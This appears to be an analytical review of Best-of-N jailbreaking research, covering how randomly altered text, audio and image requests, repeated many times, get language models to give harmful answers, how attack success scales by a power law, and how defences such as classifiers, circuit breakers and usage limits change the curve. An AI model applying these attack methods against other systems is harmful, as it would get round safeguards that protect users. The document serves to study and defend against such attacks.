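In OpenAI's tests using synthetic recordings of spoken requests about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI focused these tests on areas where it expected its existing models to do badly, so the improvement may be larger than it would be on a neutral sample.

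The testers attacked the models without the protections that the public service adds. These include safeguards like those for OpenAI's text models and automated checks that can end a voice call.

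## Whether the changes or the number of tries do the work

Each try in Best-of-N jailbreaking gives an attacker both a new version of the request and a new random answer from the model. Hughes and colleagues tried to separate the two by sending each of the 159 requests 500 times without varying it. They sent typed and spoken requests in plain form, and image requests as white text on a black background.

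### Repeating the unchanged request

After 500 tries, the varied requests had done much better than the unchanged ones:

| Input and model | ASR with changes | Ratio to ASR without changes | Implied ASR without changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 22 | about 3% |
| Text, GPT-4o | 66% | 3.5 | about 19% |
| Text, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | 3.5 | about 7% |
| Audio, GPT-4o | – | 3 | – |
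| Audio, Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 4.75 | – |
| Images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% or less | – | 0% |

The passage with these comparisons appears to swap the text rates of Sonnet and GPT-4o, besides giving the mistaken 56% image rate for Sonnet. The text rates above therefore come from the paper's cost analysis.

On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50 altered text messages succeeded on 8% of requests, about the same share as 500 unaltered ones. On GPT-4o, 50 altered messages succeeded on 42%, more than double the rate for 500 unaltered ones. But the 500 unaltered messages still got GPT-4o to answer nearly a fifth of requests at least once, which supports the view of Chouldechova and colleagues that repetition is a serious attack by itself.

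The baselines stopped at 500 tries, whereas the main image and audio results come from 7,200. Sonnet gave no harmful answers to 79,500 plain pictures. At 95% confidence, that is still compatible with plain repetition succeeding on up to about 24% of requests within 7,200 tries, compared with 33% for varied pictures. The true figure for plain repetition is probably much lower, but showing that would require a longer baseline.

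The image baseline also used only one design, white text on black. At least one newer model refuses more often when a picture is black, so models may have refused this design unusually often.

A smaller audio test on Gemini 1.5 Flash compared varying the changes between clips with applying the same changes to every clip. With the same changes, the attack success rate kept rising over 480 tries, but markedly more slowly. This suggests that variety itself helps, although the researchers tried only one constant setting.

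### Removing the model's own randomness

Hughes and colleagues also ran the attack at temperature 0, where a model almost always chooses its most likely next word. With text, the ASR fell by only 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The image results were similar. The ASR fell more with audio, in a shorter test of 1,200 tries. They suggest that audio models filter their input heavily, which would reduce the effect of the changes and make the attack depend more on randomness in the answers.

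Repeating unchanged text at temperature 0 achieved almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. The changes could therefore sustain the attack even when the answers had very little randomness. Some randomness remains at temperature 0 because commercial services spread their calculations over many machines, and small rounding differences can alter an answer. "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" describes this as a minor contributor.

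### How often a successful input works again

Most successful inputs did not keep working when the researchers resubmitted them, which suggests that the changes did not simply disable a model's refusals. At temperature 1, the resubmitted inputs got harmful answers 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The rate for images ranged from 16% on GPT-4o to 32% on GPT-4o-mini.

The audio average comes from resubmitting each successful clip to Gemini 1.5 Flash 200 times, and a minority of clips that worked reliably raised it. The median was about 2%, so half of the successful clips worked again at most about once in 50 tries.

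At temperature 0, successful text inputs tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever. Their success rate averages 33% across the six main models, compared with 29% at temperature 1. (The paper's caption gives 47% and 32%, which do not match the table's rows.) So the harmful answer was the model's usual response for roughly a third of these inputs, while the rest had succeeded partly by chance.

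Small alterations to a successful recording also mattered. The software that changes a clip's speed is partly random, so applying the same settings twice gives two files that sound the same but differ in more than half of their sound values. Resubmitting the original files to Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 14.6% of the time, while the re-rendered files succeeded 9.7%. Adding "please" and "thanks" to the request reduced the rate to 2.5%, and increasing the speed by 10% cut it by a factor of ten.

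The researchers had selected these clips because they worked, so altered versions should do worse if small details matter. An inaudible alteration made the clips a third less reliable, which shows that small details do matter.

Hughes and colleagues found little that distinguished successful inputs from failed ones. Models shown lists of successful and failed text inputs could not describe a difference, and the numerical representations of successful and failed audio clips from Whisper's encoder overlapped completely. Successful audio settings tended to cluster, and Gemini 1.5 Flash more often described successful clips as robotic and monotone, but these patterns were too weak to predict which clip would work.

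### Why both explanations can be right

The changes may be the reason an attack succeeds even if the successful input works only some of the time. Suppose a model never answers a certain request in plain form. One in a hundred altered versions has a 20% chance of getting an answer, and the rest have none. A try with a fresh change then has a 0.2% chance of success, and 1,000 such tries have about an 86% chance of at least one success. If the attacker instead picks one version at random and repeats it 1,000 times, the chance of success is only about 1%, because 99% of the versions never work.

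In this example the changes are essential, yet a version that worked once works again only 20% of the time, which is in the range the researchers measured. Hughes and colleagues similarly attribute the attack's success to the variation that changes add to the input, combined with the randomness of the model's answers, rather than to the properties of particular changes.

Biroli expressed a similar idea as a formula: an altered request succeeds with probability e^(−α − η/T). α measures the model's resistance to the request in any form, η is extra resistance drawn at random for each altered version, and T is the temperature. To measure α and η separately, Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of 100 altered versions of every request.

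On the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model's internal state just after it had read an altered request explained 69% of the variation in how often different versions succeeded. Some versions were therefore more effective than others before the model began its reply, though nobody could tell from the outside. The experiment used only text, mostly altered by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the words. Its main automated judge was the one whose verdicts human reviewers rarely confirmed.

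### The power law

The ASR rises with N, and Hughes and colleagues describe the rise with a power law: −log(ASR) = aN^(−b). The left side is zero when the attack succeeds on every request and grows as the ASR falls. The constant a is the value of −log(ASR) at N = 1, and b sets how quickly that value shrinks with more tries. Each tenfold increase in N divides −log(ASR) by 10^b.

On GPT-4o with text, the ASR was 49.4% at 100 tries and 74.4% at 1,000. In natural logarithms, −log(ASR) fell from 0.706 to 0.296, a factor of 2.39, so b is about 0.38. Dividing 0.296 by 2.39 gives 0.124, which corresponds to a predicted ASR of 88.3% at 10,000 tries. The researchers measured 88.7%.

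The same calculation comes within 1.3 points of the measured text rate on each of the other five main models. This confirms the shape of the curve, but it is an easier test than a real forecast because bootstrapping estimates the rates at 100 and 1,000 tries from all 10,000.

The researchers based their forecasts on only 1,000 tries per request. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text at 10,000 tries, and at 7,200 tries it was 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were usually too low for models with high final rates, partly because the method assumed that any request that failed in all 1,000 tries would never succeed.

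The researchers then assumed that those requests had a small chance of success. This reduced the error for Sonnet's text rate from 3.3 points to 0.9, but it overestimated the image rate by 32 points on Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both image forecasts were about double the true rate. These two models resisted image attacks best, while the assumption suited models with weak resistance.

### Unequal difficulty

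If a request has a fixed chance of success on each try, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. A power law is surprising here because it falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the power law to differences between requests. Hughes, Price and Lynch were part of the team, which reanalysed their Best-of-N data.

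Four invented requests illustrate the argument. Their chances of success on a single try are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the table gives the chance of at least one success:

| Tries | 10% request | 1% request | 0.1% request | 0.01% request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |
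| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each request's chance of success rises from 10% to near certainty within a hundredfold increase in tries. The average success rate across requests takes many more tries to rise as far, because harder requests are only starting to succeed when easier ones are already near certainty.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of requests with a very small chance p of success is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, no other distribution gives that result. In the Best-of-N data, progress on individual requests was exponential, as the theory requires.

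Besides the changes and the number of tries, success depends a good deal on the request. Some requests were fairly consistently harder than others across models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the text requests by the number of tries needed, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. Correlations between text, images and audio were moderate.

This theory also helps to interpret the resampling baselines. The curves with changes were steeper than those without. If the changes had multiplied every request's chance of success by the same amount, an exact power law would have reached each ASR in fewer tries but kept the same slope. The changes therefore seem to have helped most with requests that the model almost never answered without them.

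Llama 3 8B was an exception. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the attack broke every request on it and that its ASR rose faster than any power law, which they attribute to a lack of very hard requests. Hughes and colleagues report an ASR of 94% for a Llama model of that size and describe its curve as levelling off, because human reviewers had overturned some successes. The descriptions may differ because much the same data was graded differently.

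### How far the curve can be extended

Feng and colleagues, who compared random augmentation with ADV-LLM, derive a similar law by assuming that the requests' chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard. At high success rates, this law is equivalent to the formula Hughes and colleagues used. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted ASRs at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

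Biroli argues that the exponent is not fixed. In experiments on small open models, it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, and showed no sign of levelling off. Biroli assumes fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution implies, so progress gradually speeds up under the resulting law. When fitted to at most 100 altered versions per request, this law predicted the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. The Beta law was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

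The commercial models show little sign of this drift. On GPT-4o, the value of b calculated from the text results goes from 0.38 between 100 and 1,000 tries to 0.39 between 1,000 and 10,000. On Sonnet it goes from 0.28 to 0.27, and on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.26 to 0.24. But overturned successes and bootstrapping both tend to flatten the later part of these curves, so they could hide a rise. Biroli also chose a noise level that made the open models fairly easy to break, and the clearest drift appeared when almost no requests were left to break, a stage the commercial models never reached.

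Another dispute is whether success can grow even faster, exponentially, with more tries. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found slow growth when they sampled answers to ordinary harmful requests. Adding text optimised to weaken refusal produced exponential growth on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B, but growth was still slow on a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5. They suggest that a strong attack gives even the safest requests some minimum chance of success.

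Biroli attributes the exponential phase in such experiments to the limited number of test requests. The last rows of the invented example show this effect. Once only the hardest request is left, the average depends on that request alone and approaches 100% exponentially. In Biroli's data, the switch to the exponential phase came later with a larger test set, as this explanation predicts. This explanation could also account for Halder's result, since a stronger attack would exhaust a fixed set of requests sooner.

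All three of these papers used text in their experiments. For images and audio, the evidence for the power law is still the original fits and forecasts, which end at 7,200 tries. A request that failed on all 7,200 might have no chance of success, or a chance as high as 1 in 2,400 per try. Three-quarters of the image requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro failed every time, so a forecast for a million pictures would depend mainly on requests whose chance of success nobody has measured.

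### Defences and the slope of the curve

If a defence made every try ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker would need ten times as many tries to reach the same ASR. On GPT-4o's text curve, 10,000 tries would then reach an ASR of 74%, the rate 1,000 tries reached before, instead of 89%. Reducing b would help more, because the number of extra tries needed would grow with the ASR the attacker wanted.

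In the online discussion of the paper, Hughes wrote that circuit breakers changed the slope "a bit" compared with Llama 3. Hughes contrasted this with earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of a model complying. Training models against that attack had lowered its success without changing the slope. Hughes expected classifiers that screen requests and answers to change the slope significantly, and said the team planned to study this next.

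The evidence on circuit breakers is uncertain because the automated grader had a false positive rate of 43% on this model. If that rate is the share of flagged answers that reviewers overturned, false alarms ended about four in ten runs early, which alone would flatten the curve.

Hughes and colleagues also tested Cygnet, a hosted system from the company GraySwan that combined circuit breakers with undisclosed defences. The standard text attack succeeded on 5% of requests within 6,000 tries, but a version adapted to Cygnet reached 67%. In 90% of the answers flagged as harmful, Cygnet stopped partway through, after it had already given some harmful information. A filter that checked the whole answer before releasing any of it would avoid that failure.

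Whether a classifier changes the slope probably depends on how it makes mistakes. If it misses one harmful answer in a hundred at random, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many tries, and the slope stays the same. If it always catches certain requests or the answers to them, those requests never succeed, and the curve levels off below 100%. Adding a classifier doesn't guarantee much protection, since VoiceShield barely reduced the success of repeated spoken attacks.

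Usage limits directly cap N, the number of tries per request. For text, a cap of 100 tries instead of 10,000 would have reduced the ASR from 89% to 49% on GPT-4o, and from 50% to 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such a limit would help most with models that already resist well, since a larger share of their failures come after many tries. Hughes and colleagues did not test such limits as a defence or measure how soon a provider's account monitoring would detect thousands of versions of one request.
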